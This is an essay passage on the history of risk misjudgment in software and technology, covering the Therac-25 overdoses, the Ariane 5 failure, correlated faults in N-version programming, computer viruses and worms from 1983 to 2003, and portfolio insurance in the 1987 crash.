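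After the Hamilton accident, AECL's engineers couldn't reproduce the fault, and the company told the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it "cannot be firm on the exact cause of the accident". But it also told hospitals that the new switch arrangement had reduced the hazard rate by a factor of at least 100,000. Leveson and Turner suspect that AECL got this figure by multiplying the switch's failure probability by those of the other interlocks. When a patient at Yakima developed a striped burn that December, the staff considered her heating pad and chemotherapy as possible causes. Their physicist later wrote that, given such an improvement in safety, they had not believed the accelerator could have malfunctioned. Because the users trusted a figure that left out software, they stopped suspecting the machine, and AECL didn't get the feedback that might have corrected the figure.

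Fritz Hager, the physicist at the Tyler hospital, found an error. In both Tyler accidents, the operator had typed "x" for X-ray by mistake, then moved the cursor up and changed it to "e" for electron. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and after the first part of that period the program no longer registered changes. If she finished the correction within the eight seconds, the turntable moved to the electron position while other settings stayed at their X-ray values. The console then showed too low a dose because the radiation had overwhelmed the detectors. In the first accident, the operator pressed the key to proceed, as she usually did when the machine paused, and the patient was irradiated again.

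Hager and the operator had to practise before they could type fast enough to produce the fault at will. An AECL engineer reported that he couldn't reproduce it until Hager told him to type faster. The danger had grown as the operator became better at her job, and no record of component failures would have revealed that pattern.

In September 1986 AECL told the FDA that its planned corrections improved safety by "many orders of magnitude" and virtually eliminated the possibility of lethal doses like those at Tyler. Four months later a different error caused the second Yakima patient's overdose. The program checked the turntable only when a one-byte counter was not zero. One byte can count only to 255, so on every 256th pass the counter returned to zero and the program skipped the check. The operator happened to press the "set" button at that moment. An AECL manager said that the changes planned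 after Tyler, which the clinics had not yet received, would have prevented this accident.

The best evidence about the missing interlocks comes from the older Therac-20. After the Tyler accidents, Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago's radiation therapy centre, looked for the same error in his Therac-20. Its fuses had always blown and its breakers tripped more often when a new class of students arrived, and he found that the students were triggering the error by editing the settings in unusual ways. For years the error had only blown fuses, because the Therac-20's protective circuits stopped the beam from coming on.

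AECL understandably left software errors out of its 1983 analysis, since it had no good way to measure them. Relying on that software in place of interlocks is much harder to defend, because the analysis gave no information about the risk of doing so. After the Hamilton accident, an independent consultant recommended a separate device to verify the turntable's position in September 1985, and Canada's radiation regulator asked for one that November. In February 1987, AECL announced that it would fit one. Lawsuits and the cost of a recall also gave the company reasons to deny a fault, so it is unclear how much of its confidence came from engineering habit. The hospital physicists had no special training in software either, as far as the record shows, but they could see the injuries and experiment on the machine.

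### Ariane 5

The European rocket Ariane 5 broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight on 4 June 1996. A lone programmer and poor records don't explain its loss, though they might explain much of what went wrong with the Therac-25. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) praises the programme's engineering and documentation. Several companies had reviewed the design at every level.

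The rocket measured its orientation and movement with an inertial reference system, a unit with its own gyroscopes, accelerometers and computer. It carried two of these units with identical hardware and software, one active and one ready to take over. Their design, particularly the software, was practically the same as on the previous rocket, Ariane 4.

Part of that software aligned the instruments before launch. It had no use after lift-off, but it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight. On earlier models, this had let the launch team quickly restart an interrupted countdown, which they did once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different countdown and didn't need the feature, but the engineers kept it, presumably because they thought it unwise to change software that had worked well on Ariane 4.

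The alignment routine calculated a value related to the rocket's horizontal velocity and converted it from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 builds up horizontal velocity much faster than Ariane 4, and about 37 seconds into the launch sequence the value passed that limit. The standby unit shut down, and within 72 milliseconds the active unit shut down for the same reason. The active unit sent diagnostic data that the main computer treated as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles to their limits, the rocket veered until the air tore its boosters away, and the self-destruct system went off.

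The engineers had looked for this kind of error and identified seven variables that might overflow during conversion. They protected only four, because they wanted to keep the unit's computer below 80 per cent of its capacity and reasoned that the other three were either physically limited or had a large safety margin. They were right about the horizontal value on Ariane 4. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board found no evidence that anyone had checked the unprotected variables against Ariane 5's trajectory. The partners had agreed to leave that trajectory out of the unit's specification.

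The overflow did not have to destroy the rocket. The specification required a unit to shut down its processor after any such error. This makes sense if errors come from damaged components, because the healthy standby then takes over, but in this case the rule shut down two healthy units. The board traced the rule to a culture in the Ariane programme of "only addressing random hardware failures". It recommended that engineers reverse the programme's assumption and treat software as faulty until the best available methods show that it is correct.

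The units had also passed environmental tests more severe than Ariane 5 required. But nobody had tested one with signals from a simulated Ariane 5 flight, which would have exposed the error. In 1992 the programme decided to use software models instead of the real units in its full simulations. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board accepted the technical arguments for this but saw a definite risk in assuming that use on Ariane 4 had validated the equipment. Flight history is good evidence that a valve will work, provided that the new rocket doesn't strain it more than the old one did. The engineers needed to ask whether Ariane 5 would put more strain on a number in the program too, but most of them probably didn't think a faster trajectory could do that.

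### Twenty-seven programs and one million tests

If identical copies fail together, an obvious remedy is to have different people write the program separately. In this method, called N-version programming, the machine runs all the versions and takes the majority answer, so the other versions outvote any one programmer's mistake. Engineers had already applied the idea by the mid-1980s. For example, two different programs controlled the slats and flaps of the Airbus A310. The usual reliability calculation treated the versions as independent, like the two shut-off channels.

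Knight and Leveson tested that assumption. They gave students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, the same specification for a simple anti-missile program, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. They told the students not to discuss the work with each other, and 27 students produced a version that passed 200 acceptance tests. The researchers then ran every version on one million randomly generated cases and compared its answers with those of a reference program that had been through several million tests.

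Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99 per cent of the time. But two or more programs failed on the same case 1,255 times, and on two of those cases eight failed. Independent failures would have produced about 127 cases with more than one failure, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Knight and Leveson's test statistic was 100.5, and any value above 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99 per cent level.

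Versions written at different universities still shared faults, and the most experienced real-time programmer's version had several in common with others. The students tended to make mistakes on the same difficult parts of the problem. For instance, a program can decide whether three points lie on a straight line by checking whether the angle between them is zero or 180 degrees, but more than one student forgot one of the two possibilities. This mistake made one version fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first version also failed on each of those 37 occasions.

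Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students objected that the experiment had a casual development process and that their own studies had given different results. Knight and Leveson answer in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the supposedly conflicting study never tested independence. They add that a NASA-led experiment with 20 programs from four universities reached the same conclusion as theirs. Their reply is strong on independence, but their own experiment is weaker evidence about large commercial systems, because its programs had at most about 1,000 lines and most of the programmers had little work experience.

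Knight and Leveson's figures suggest that N-version programming is useful, and they did not conclude otherwise. A single version failed on average about 70 times in 100,000 cases and a voting group of three about 4 times, so voting cut failures roughly seventeenfold. If the versions had failed independently, at the same individual rates, voting would have cut failures about 600-fold. An engineer who used the hardware formula would therefore have correctly expected a benefit but greatly overestimated its size. The same holds for AI-written software, at least on this problem. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) counted 429 shared failures among 48 programs where independence predicted about 115, although voting still cut the average number of failures by two-thirds.

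### What carried over from hardware

Of the hardware safety methods, physical interlocks transferred best to software-controlled machines. AECL's final repairs included a circuit that shut off the beam after a single excessive pulse, whatever the software was doing, and a separate sensor for the turntable. Ed Miller, an FDA official who worked on the case, wrote that the agency couldn't be certain that every dangerous software problem had been found, but he was confident that the added safety features would prevent catastrophic results. An interlock limits the harm from errors that nobody has found, so his confidence didn't depend on an estimate of how many remained in the program.

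Hazard analysis was also useful once the analysts included the software. *Safety analysis of the Therac-25*, a sidebar to Leveson and Turner's article, describes AECL's second analysis. The company now assumed a software failure rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour. It treated any combination of software faults as a single event, so the analysts did not rely on software to catch a problem that software had started. If the 1983 figures were also hourly rates, the new one was between 25,000 and ten million times higher. Leveson and Turner doubt that one rate can describe every kind of software error, and compare using one to giving every possible fault in a car the same probability. But they agree that the fault tree was valuable for showing which combinations of failures lead to an overdose. This helps a designer decide where to put an interlock even when the probabilities are guesses.

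Leveson goes further and rejects probabilistic risk assessment for systems that contain software. She writes that in every software accident she had studied over 30 years, someone had used such an assessment to convince decision makers that the accident couldn't happen. Her evidence comes from accidents, so it leaves out any assessments that turned out to be right. She also cites the US Navy's submarine safety programme, which bases decisions on verifiable observations and tests and doesn't allow predicted probabilities. The Navy had lost about one submarine every three years before the programme began in 1963, and in the next 54 years it lost none that the programme covered. The programme changed much more than the use of probabilities, so the comparison supports its approach as a whole more than its rule against them.

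Interlocks work only if the system has a safe state to fall back on. A radiation machine can turn off its beam. Swedish railways used two separately written programs to control signals in the Gothenburg area, and if the programs disagreed, the lights turned red. A rocket 37 seconds into its launch has no safe state, so the Ariane board suggested that the failing units should have kept sending their best estimate of the rocket's orientation.

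## Computer viruses and worms, 1983 to 2003: dismissal followed by exaggeration

People write computer viruses on purpose, and viruses spread between machines, unlike the errors in the Therac-25 and Ariane 5 programs, which were accidental and did harm only in the machines that ran those programs. Many experienced programmers dismissed viruses in the 1980s, probably because they had not dealt with deliberate sabotage or spreading faults in their own work. By 1992 some computer experts were exaggerating the danger instead, and newspapers quoted them as expecting one virus to wipe millions of PCs in a single day.

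A virus is a program that copies itself into other programs, or into the part of a disk that a computer runs when it starts. It reaches a new machine when someone shares an infected program or disk, usually without knowing it is infected. A worm copies itself from machine to machine over a network without anyone's help. The US General Accounting Office (GAO, 1989) points out that viruses and worms can have identical effects, and many people used "virus" for both.

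### Cohen's experiments

On 3 November 1983, Fred Cohen, a doctoral student at the University of Southern California, came up with the virus as an experiment for a weekly seminar on computer security. *Experiments with Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1984) describes how he wrote the first one in eight hours on a shared computer running Unix. He hid it in a new program that drew diagrams of the file system, and offered the program to other users on the system's bulletin board. He carried out every infection by hand to keep control, and the virus did no damage.

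In each of five trials, Cohen gained every privilege on the system in under an hour. The average was under 30 minutes, and the fastest took less than five. Even people who knew about the attack caught the virus. Cohen had expected to succeed, but the speed surprised him.

The virus did not need a software bug, and Cohen deliberately avoided using any. On Unix, a program runs with the rights of whoever starts it. If a student runs an infected program, the virus can alter any program that the student may alter. When a colleague runs one of those, the virus gains the colleague's rights as well. Sooner or later an administrator runs an infected program, and the virus can then change anything on the machine. The operating system is meant to allow every one of these steps, so correcting every error in it would have left it just as vulnerable to the virus.

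When the administrators heard the results, they banned further security experiments, including planned work on tracing viruses and strengthening passwords. Cohen then spent months asking to test other kinds of system. He had prototypes to show, including one that a novice had written alone in 20 hours, and he offered to let security staff supervise everything. The security officer would not read the proposals, and the administrators refused. This is Cohen's account. The administrators were responsible for other users' files and had good reason to forbid attacks on a live system, but they had much less reason to refuse him edited copies of their logs, which could have shown how far a virus would spread.

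In July 1984 Cohen got two weeks on a Univac computer that followed the Bell-LaPadula model, a set of rules for protecting military secrets. Under these rules, users cannot read files above their clearance or write to files below it, so secrets cannot leak downwards. But a program can travel upwards, from a user with low clearance to one with high clearance. Cohen had never used a Univac, but after 26 hours of computer time he showed about ten administrators, programmers and security officers a virus that moved to a higher security level. The model's designers were experts in computer security, but they had designed it to stop leaks.

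Cohen also received permission that August to measure how people shared programs on Unix systems. A few users accounted for most of the sharing. Administrators tended to try new programs as soon as someone announced them, so the accounts with the most power were among the easiest to infect. Cohen suggested that administrators use separate accounts for everyday work, one of several simple changes he thought would slow a virus greatly. His five trials on one machine cannot show how fast a virus would take over others, but a virus could spread the same way wherever people shared programs.

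### Why experienced programmers dismissed viruses

Peter Norton compared viruses to crocodiles in the sewers about four years after these experiments. Solomon names neither the interviewer nor the publication, so it is hard to know what Norton was asked. Solomon also says that a British expert, whom he does not name, claimed to have a proof that viruses were a figment of the imagination.

Two other dismissals are better documented, because both men described their change of mind to *Time* in 1988. Mitchell Kapor, founder of the software company Lotus Development, came to believe in the threat when a virus infected some of his associates' computers. A. K. Dewdney, a columnist for *Scientific American*, had at first thought the outbreaks "much ado about nothing" but by then considered them a bigger threat than he had imagined.

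Dewdney's dismissal is more surprising because he had published an article on self-copying programs in May 1984. It described Core War, a game that began among programmers at Bell Laboratories. Players wrote programs to multiply in a computer's memory and destroy each other, then erased the programs when time was up. If a program got out of control, someone could shut the machine down. People who knew self-copying programs from this game had only seen them multiply inside one machine.

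Norton's work on disk faults was probably misleading in another way. Unlike ordinary bugs, viruses involve an adversary that searches for a system's weak points and can change its methods to avoid detection. In 1987 a virus at Lehigh University in Pennsylvania infected only COMMAND.COM, a central file of the PC's operating system. It destroyed its host's data after four copies, so it never spread beyond the university. But it received a lot of publicity, and PC users learned to watch COMMAND.COM. According to Solomon, the Jerusalem virus avoided that file for this reason. The Stoned virus also benefited, because it infected the start-up sector of disks while people were looking elsewhere.

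The early sceptics had some evidence. The Lehigh virus and another at Yale barely spread, and even Solomon recalls only scattered outbreaks in 1988. *Time* gave an estimate of 250,000 infected computers in nine months, but also warned that security consultants and the computer press had an interest in making the threat sound dramatic. That interest was a good reason to doubt the numbers, but not to deny that viruses existed. Kapor's revised view, that viruses weren't the fall of Western civilisation "but the problem is real and the threat is serious", has held up well.

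Staff who ran larger computers often saw viruses as a problem for PC owners. A spokesman for the computer-services company EDS told *Time* that its mainframes had "a whole regimen of quality control". Yet in December 1987 a Christmas greeting had clogged IBM's worldwide network of 350,000 terminals within days. Anyone who typed "Christmas", as the message instructed, sent a copy to everyone on their electronic mailing list. Quality control of a company's own software does little to stop a program that its staff start themselves. *The Morris Worm* (Orman, 2003) reports that many Unix users similarly dismissed viruses as a "hygiene" problem for people who swapped games.

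### The worm of November 1988

On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm that attacked Unix computers on the internet. *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit ruling that upheld his conviction, says he wanted to expose poor security. He meant the worm to spread widely, use little computing time and escape notice.

The worm could enter a computer in four ways. It exploited a flaw in a mail program and another in a program that gave out information about users, guessed passwords, and used arrangements that let people move between trusted machines without a password. These methods worked, but Morris badly misjudged how quickly copies would accumulate.

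The worm checked whether a computer already had a copy and normally left it alone if it did. Morris worried that administrators would protect their machines by making them falsely report a copy, so he had the worm copy itself anyway every seventh time it got that response. He thought this was safe because shutting down a computer removed the worm, and people typically did that every week or two. But while a machine that receives seven visits between shutdowns gains only one extra copy, one that receives 700 gains 100, and every extra copy then sends out visits of its own. Orman writes that a hundred or more copies could be running on one machine. The computers slowed down or crashed, which made the worm obvious.

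Morris was skilled at breaking into computers and had practised. *With Microscope and Tweezers* (Eichin and Rochlis, 1989) reports that mail logs at Cornell show tests of the mail attack from 19 October. But these tests would not have shown him how copies of the worm would build up across thousands of machines. Orman thinks nobody knew how fast a worm could spread on the internet. The existing models depended on how often people exchanged software, and most internet sites shared little of it. Many people assumed that computers connected only by email were safe from worms.

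When Morris saw what was happening, he contacted a friend at Harvard, and they sent an anonymous message explaining how to stop the worm. The worm had clogged the route, so the message took more than a day to reach MIT. Morris later received three years of probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

Eichin and Rochlis trace the usual estimate of 6,000 infected computers to remarks by two MIT officials. On the evening after the release, the officials told a television crew that the internet had 60,000 computers and that the worm had infected perhaps 10 per cent of the 2,000 at MIT. Reporters applied the 10 per cent to the whole internet. The infection rate was "a pure guess", and some reports turned the result into "at least 6,000". GAO also gives a lower estimate, of 1,000 to 3,000, by a Harvard researcher who had questioned users over the internet. The same researcher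 put the cost at between $100,000 and $10 million.

GAO found that the worm had benefited from known weaknesses, especially bad passwords. In an earlier study of more than 100 password files, researchers had guessed up to 30 per cent of the passwords using just the account name and a couple of variations. Many of those managing the computers did so part-time, alongside their own research, and often lacked the skill to deal with an attack. Defence officials said the flaw in the mail program came from a testing feature that the suppliers should have turned off.

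Repairs were also slow. Programmers at Berkeley posted corrections for both software flaws within two days, but more than a month later several manufacturers had reportedly still not supplied their own. Later that November and in December, intruders broke into several sites through a different flaw, in a file-transfer program, for which Berkeley had sent out a correction in October. The research company Mitre had installed that correction on many of its computers but not on the one the intruders entered.

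The worm destroyed no files, although experts told GAO that a slightly different version could have done so. Denning (1989), in *The internet worm*, cautioned that an attack on an open research network is weak evidence about the closed networks used for critical operations.

### Michelangelo

After 1988 few computer experts denied that viruses existed, and the more common mistake was to exaggerate the danger. In 1989 there were reports of a virus called Datacrime, which would erase part of the hard disk on any day from 13 October to the end of the year. Solomon and his colleagues knew that it was unlikely to spread, but magazines embellished the story, and the Dutch police sold a detection program that raised false alarms. Solomon thinks it highly likely that no American user had the virus.

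The Michelangelo scare of 1992 was much larger. The virus spread when someone switched on a PC with an infected floppy disk in the drive. The PC tried to start from the floppy, which copied the virus to the hard disk, and the virus then infected other floppies used in that machine. On 6 March, the artist's birthday, it would overwrite data on the hard disk.

In January 1992 a large American manufacturer announced that it had accidentally shipped 500 PCs carrying the Michelangelo virus. *Computer Viruses and "False Authority Syndrome"* (Rosenberger, 1995) traces how the story grew. One news agency reported that the virus might hit hundreds of thousands of computers. Another soon wrote of millions, attributing an estimate of five million to John McAfee, who ran an anti-virus company. At the height of the scare, a Reuters report claimed that the virus would hit one in four American PCs.

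McAfee's part in this is disputed. In Infosecurity Magazine's *McAfee & Michelangelo*, Aryeh Goretsky, who worked with McAfee at the time, recalls him telling a reporter that he didn't know how many PCs had the virus and that it could be 5,000 or five million. Goretsky says this became a firm five million as it was repeated. That is plausible, but he was recalling a colleague's conversation many years later. White, Kephart and Chess (1995), in *Computer Viruses*, cite McAfee's television appearance on 5 March, the day before the virus was due to strike, as one source of the huge predictions. He was quoting other experts, so he was at least passing on large numbers. Graham Cluley's *Memories of the Michelangelo virus* (2012) notes that McAfee's company raised $42 million on the stock market that October.

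Nobody counted the damage properly. Rosenberger puts it at 10,000 to 20,000 computers, based on reports from around the world. Solomon estimated 5,000 to 10,000, but Infosecurity Magazine could not find out how he reached that figure. Cluley, who worked for Solomon's company, remembers it receiving a few dozen reports and suspects that some callers blamed the virus for unrelated faults. If Rosenberger's and Solomon's estimates are roughly right, five million was between 250 and 1,000 times too high.

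Some of the people who had predicted millions argued that the publicity had prevented the damage. It did make many people check their computers, so the low damage alone cannot refute them. Better evidence comes from the records of an IBM laboratory that was monitoring several hundred thousand PCs, mostly in large companies. In the weeks before 6 March, people searching for Michelangelo found Stoned about three times as often. In the last quarter of 1991, all viruses together had caused about one incident per 1,000 PCs in the IBM sample, whereas the Reuters claim implied that Michelangelo alone was on 250 in every 1,000. Home users and universities had less protection than these companies, but their infection rates would have had to be hundreds of times higher for the claim to be true.

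White and colleagues also estimated that ordinary hardware failures would destroy about as many hard disks that day as Michelangelo would. Their laboratory at IBM developed anti-virus software, so the company had nothing obvious to gain by playing down the threat. The prediction of millions was an overstatement given what experts knew in March 1992, and several said so at the time.

### False Authority Syndrome

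Rosenberger, who wrote and lectured about virus myths, blamed much of the scare on "False Authority Syndrome". People with this syndrome feel competent to talk about viruses because they have a certain job title, are skilled in another area of computing or simply know how to use a computer. Those skilled in another area are the experts from neighbouring fields, and he was especially critical of network administrators. Many became their company's virus expert because their job description mentioned network security, and their experience with networks made them confident about viruses.

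At a lecture in 1991, the network administrator of a law firm told Rosenberger that the firm would close for good if a destructive virus reached its computers. Rosenberger asked what would happen in a fire. The administrator said that wouldn't be a problem, because the firm kept copies of its data elsewhere and had contracts for emergencies. Rosenberger suggested that in that case the firm should respond to a virus by burning down the building. The administrator had already prepared for the loss of every computer in the office but hadn't seen that much the same plan would work for a virus. (Copies made after an infection may carry the virus too, so the firm would have needed some older ones.)

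Security staff knew more, but they could do more damage when they were wrong. Wolfgang Stiller, who wrote an anti-virus program, told Rosenberger that good security specialists tended to understand viruses. But he had also met a fair number who knew nothing about them or had misconceptions, and listeners gave those errors extra weight. Stiller said a security specialist would invariably claim to know as much about viruses as he did, although he would never claim to know as much about security as the specialist.

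Rosenberger's only figures come from the polling firm Empirical Research Systems, which surveyed corporate employees with security duties in 1991. Of these employees, 43 per cent had formed their opinions about viruses just by reading newspapers, and the firm estimated that two-thirds knew too little about the subject. Reporters then interviewed people like these for their next articles. A reader who saw the same claim from a newspaper and a local expert could therefore mistake them for independent sources, when the expert had got it from a newspaper.

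The bad advice sometimes left people less safe. The most common viruses infected the start-up sectors of floppy disks and didn't travel in downloaded programs. Yet many administrators warned against programs from bulletin boards, the dial-up services where people exchanged files. This was a reasonable guess, since viruses travel in shared software and people shared a lot of it there. Meanwhile people trusted disks from reputable companies, and Intel accidentally shipped more than 800 infected with the Michelangelo virus. Even Norton, who by 1992 had co-written a book on anti-virus software, rejected the myth about bulletin boards.

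Rosenberger's essay is a polemic, and most of its evidence is anecdotal. He doesn't say how large the survey was or what counted as adequate knowledge. He picked people who were wrong, so his examples can't show how often administrators gave good advice. Several of the examples are about shop assistants, who had little expertise of any kind. He also had a forecast to defend, because he had publicly predicted "only 10,000 hits total, worldwide" from Michelangelo.

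He also wrote confidently that real experts considered bulletin boards and the internet an extremely safe source of software, a claim that depended on the technology of the day. In the same year, White and colleagues warned that the internet could make the virus problem substantially worse.

### How the IBM researchers measured and modelled viruses

Unlike the people in Rosenberger's stories, the researchers at IBM had a continuous record of real infections. In *How Prevalent are Computer Viruses?*, Kephart and White (1992) used reports that staff made when incidents happened, because people often forget or miscount past incidents. The companies they studied had anti-virus software, trained users and a central office for reports, so their infection rates were probably lower than elsewhere. But most incidents began with a disk from outside the company, so the number of incidents involving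 each virus also gave an indication of how common that virus was in the wider world.

Part of the exaggeration came from misreading a survey. The market-research company Dataquest had asked organisations whether they had found any viruses, but the *New York Times* reported the result as if 63 per cent of 600,000 individual users had experienced one. For 1990, Dataquest's figure was 26 per cent of organisations, which Kephart and White converted to 0.42 incidents per 1,000 PCs. At that rate, the chance of at least one incident in a year is about 4 per cent for an organisation with 100 PCs, 34 per cent with 1,000 and 98.5 per cent with 10,000. A large company was therefore almost certain to find a virus somewhere, even though hardly any of its computers had one. Kephart and White thought such reports made the problem look about 1,000 times worse than it was.

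Forecasters also assumed that infections would keep doubling at a fixed rate. Peter Tippett, using surveys by the anti-virus company Certus, predicted exponential growth for every virus until about 20 per cent of computers were infected. But the overall doubling time kept getting longer. Certus put it at 1.8 months for the year to June 1990, later data from that year gave four or five months, and IBM's figures for 1991 gave twelve. A curve fitted to IBM's data for the first three quarters of 1990 would have predicted a ninefold rise by the end of 1991, but the actual rise was two and a half times.

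To explain the slower growth, the IBM researchers borrowed a simple model from the study of disease. In this model, every computer is either infected or not. Each day an infected computer has some chance of passing on the virus (the birth rate) and some chance that its owner will discover and remove it (the death rate). While most machines are uninfected, the birth rate divided by the death rate is the average number of new infections each infected machine causes. The epidemic threshold, which also mattered in the recombinant DNA debate, is the point where this number equals one.

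Suppose an infected PC passes on a virus once every 100 days on average. If owners take 80 days on average to notice, each infection causes 0.8 new ones. A hundred cases then lead to 80, then 64, and after ten rounds only about 11. If owners take 125 days, each infection causes 1.25 new ones, and a hundred cases lead to about 930 after ten rounds. Whether the same virus dies out or spreads therefore depends on how quickly owners notice it. Even at the higher rate, a virus that starts on a single machine dies out by chance four times in five in this model.

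Windows provided a good test of the idea. It often failed to start on a PC infected with a file virus, which attaches itself to program files. Owners had to repair the machine, so they removed the virus whether or not they knew it was there. Start-up viruses, which sit in the start-up sector, usually left Windows running, and people didn't notice them. In 1994 the IBM researchers predicted that file viruses would keep declining and that some rare start-up viruses would become common. Both had happened by 1995. File viruses were already declining before the prediction, so the prediction about start-up viruses is more impressive.

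Even successful viruses spread slowly, which the threshold alone doesn't explain. White and colleagues attribute this to local sharing. People mostly swapped disks with the same few colleagues, so an infected machine soon had few new machines to infect. In a row of offices where each person swaps disks only with the neighbours on either side, the infection can grow only at its two ends, so it adds about the same number of machines every week instead of doubling. A virus on floppy disks therefore took months or years to become common.

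Kephart and White's *Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence* (1993) proposes that when someone finds an infected machine, they should also check the machines it exchanges software with. Local sharing makes this effective, because those machines are the most likely to have caught the virus. IBM's records suggest that good organisation helped. When companies in the sample were first introducing anti-virus measures, an average incident involved 3.4 PCs, and by 1991 it involved 1.6.

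### From floppy disks to Slammer

White and colleagues knew that these reassuring results depended on how people exchanged software. In 1995 they wrote that viruses could spread remarkably fast on worldwide networks, and that defences would probably have to respond faster than people could. They noted that internet outbreaks had so far died out, but warned that later ones might not.

ICTP, a physics institute in Trieste, later published an account of simulations in which the internet had no epidemic threshold, so even a weakly infectious virus could persist. This happens because a few computers have far more connections than the rest. In a standard version of the model, a virus persists if its rate of spread along each link, divided by the rate of removal, exceeds ⟨*k*⟩/⟨*k*²⟩, where *k* is a computer's number of links and the brackets mean an average over all computers.

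In a network of 1,000 computers with ten links each, the average of *k* is 10 and the average of *k*² is 100, so the threshold is 0.1. If 990 of them instead have five links and the other ten have 505, the average is still ten links, but the average of *k*² rises to 2,575 and the threshold falls to about 0.004. The threshold never reaches zero in a finite network, but it can be too low to offer any protection. Cohen had found the same kind of inequality in 1984. A few users did most of the sharing, and he recommended protecting them first.

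In January 2003 a worm called Slammer infected servers running Microsoft database software. It fitted into a single packet, the unit in which networks carry data, and each infected machine sent copies to random addresses without waiting for a reply. At first the number of infected machines doubled in seconds. If each doubling took ten seconds, one infected machine would lead to 64 in a minute and more than 260,000 in three minutes, provided there were enough machines to infect.

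The IBM model of births and deaths can still describe Slammer's spread. The worm's birth rate was enormous, and its death rate was close to zero at first because nobody can find and clean a computer in a few seconds. It also chose addresses at random, so it avoided the local sharing that had slowed viruses on disks. Slammer reached most vulnerable machines within minutes, but an administrator who had learned from the 1990s that a new virus takes months to become common would have expected plenty of time to prepare.

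## Automated trading, 1987 to 2012: risks that arose between programs

Every copy of the Slammer worm ran the same code, which its author had written to spread. The computer models that investors followed when they sold in October 1987 came from several firms, none of which intended harm. But each model responded to the market price, and the resulting sales changed the price that the other models responded to. An engineer could have tested each model separately and found nothing wrong.

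### How portfolio insurance worked

Portfolio insurance was meant to let a pension fund keep much of its money in shares while limiting its possible loss. The direct way to do that is to buy a put option, which gives its owner the right to sell shares at a set price on a set date. A fund with shares worth 100 and the right to sell them for 80 can't end up with less than 80, before subtracting the price of the option. Large funds often couldn't find a suitable put, so portfolio insurers offered to produce similar protection by trading.

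The theory came from the economists Fischer Black, Myron Scholes and Robert Merton, who worked out around 1970 what an option should cost. MacKenzie and Bamford explain in *Counterperformativity* that the three showed how to copy an option exactly with a changing mixture of shares and cash. A fund that wants the protection of a put sells some shares whenever the price falls and buys some back whenever it rises. The proof assumes that trading costs nothing, that each price change is independent of the last and that very large changes almost never happen.

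Traders had good reason to respect the theory. On the day the Chicago options exchange opened in 1973, one of the model's first users found that options were selling for 30 to 40 per cent more than it predicted. He telephoned Scholes to say the model was a joke. Scholes and Merton checked their work and convinced him that the options were overpriced, so he could profit by selling them.

Hayne Leland and Mark Rubinstein, finance professors at the University of California, Berkeley, turned the theory into a product and sold it through their own firm. After the crash, Rubinstein (1988) wrote in *Portfolio Insurance and the Market Crash* that every such program required low trading costs and price continuity. Price continuity means prices move in small steps, so a fund can always sell near the last price.

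A simplified rule shows why price continuity matters. Suppose a fund is worth 100 and must not fall below 80. It keeps three times the difference, 60, in shares and the other 40 in cash. If share prices fall by 10 per cent, the shares are worth 54 and the whole fund 94. The fund is now 14 above its floor, so the rule allows it 42 in shares, and it sells 12. If prices fall another 5 per cent, it sells 4.2 more. As the fund nears its floor, it holds fewer shares and so loses less from each further fall.

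On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones index of leading American shares fell 22.6 per cent. A fund with a floor of 80 that began the day with 60 in shares and 40 in cash would have finished it with about 86, without selling anything. A bolder fund that kept five times the difference between its value and its floor in shares would have started with all 100 in shares and, unless it could sell as prices fell, finished with 77, below its floor.

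### When many funds follow the same rule

The manager of one small fund can ignore the effect of the fund's sales on the price, but not when enough funds follow the same rule. Suppose that whenever share prices fall 1 per cent, the insured funds sell enough to push them down another 0.5 per cent. That second fall makes the funds sell again, which lowers prices another 0.25 per cent, and the falls eventually add up to 2 per cent. If twice as many funds follow the rule, each fall of 1 per cent causes another of 1 per cent, and prices keep falling until other buyers step in or the funds run out of shares. The epidemic threshold for computer viruses works the same way.

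A manager who tested the strategy on past prices would have seen none of this, because those prices came from years when few funds used it. The selling also breaks the theory's assumption that each price change is independent of the last, since insurers sell because prices have just fallen. MacKenzie and Bamford use the 1987 crash as their main example of counterperformativity, their term for hedging that undermines the model behind it.

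At least one economist described the danger before the crash. Grossman (1987) compared a real put option with the home-made kind in *An Analysis of the Implications for Stock and Futures Price Volatility*, a paper he prepared for a conference that June. When many investors want protection, the price of a real put goes up. Buyers learn protection is expensive, and people with spare money learn they may soon be able to buy shares cheaply. A home-made put has no market price, so nobody learns how many others plan to sell.

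Grossman built a model with three dates. On the first, some fraction of investors adopt portfolio insurance, and other investors decide how much money to keep ready for bargains. On the second, news arrives and the insured investors trade. On the third, prices return to what the shares are worth. The bargain hunters don't know how many investors are insured, so they keep enough money ready for an average number. If the number is high, they can't buy everything on offer, and bad news on the second date pushes prices down further than it should.

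Grossman did not forecast a crash. He thought the effects on the market so far were minuscule compared with what would happen if half of all pension fund managers adopted such strategies. But he had recognized that everyone needed to know how much money was under portfolio insurance, and that nobody did. That amount more than quadrupled during 1987, according to the Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), whose findings are usually called the Brady report after its chairman, the banker Nicholas Brady.

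### What the insurers believed

Leland considered the strategy a refinement of what investors already did. In a 1980 article he wrote that some old rules of thumb, such as "run with your winners, cut your losses", came close to the best strategy for certain types of investor. The insurers also knew that a large order could move the price. Grossman describes their brokers' use of "sunshine trading", which meant announcing a big sale in advance so that buyers had time to gather. This made sense for a single order on an ordinary day, but a fund that has to sell during a rapid fall has little time to announce anything.

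Leland and Rubinstein were therefore experts in an adjacent field. Option theory covers how one investor can copy an option in a market that keeps working. Portfolio insurance would fail mainly if everyone wanted to sell at once, and option theory doesn't cover how many buyers a market will have at short notice. Grossman was also a financial economist, but he had worked for a decade on the information that prices carry, which was much closer to the problem.

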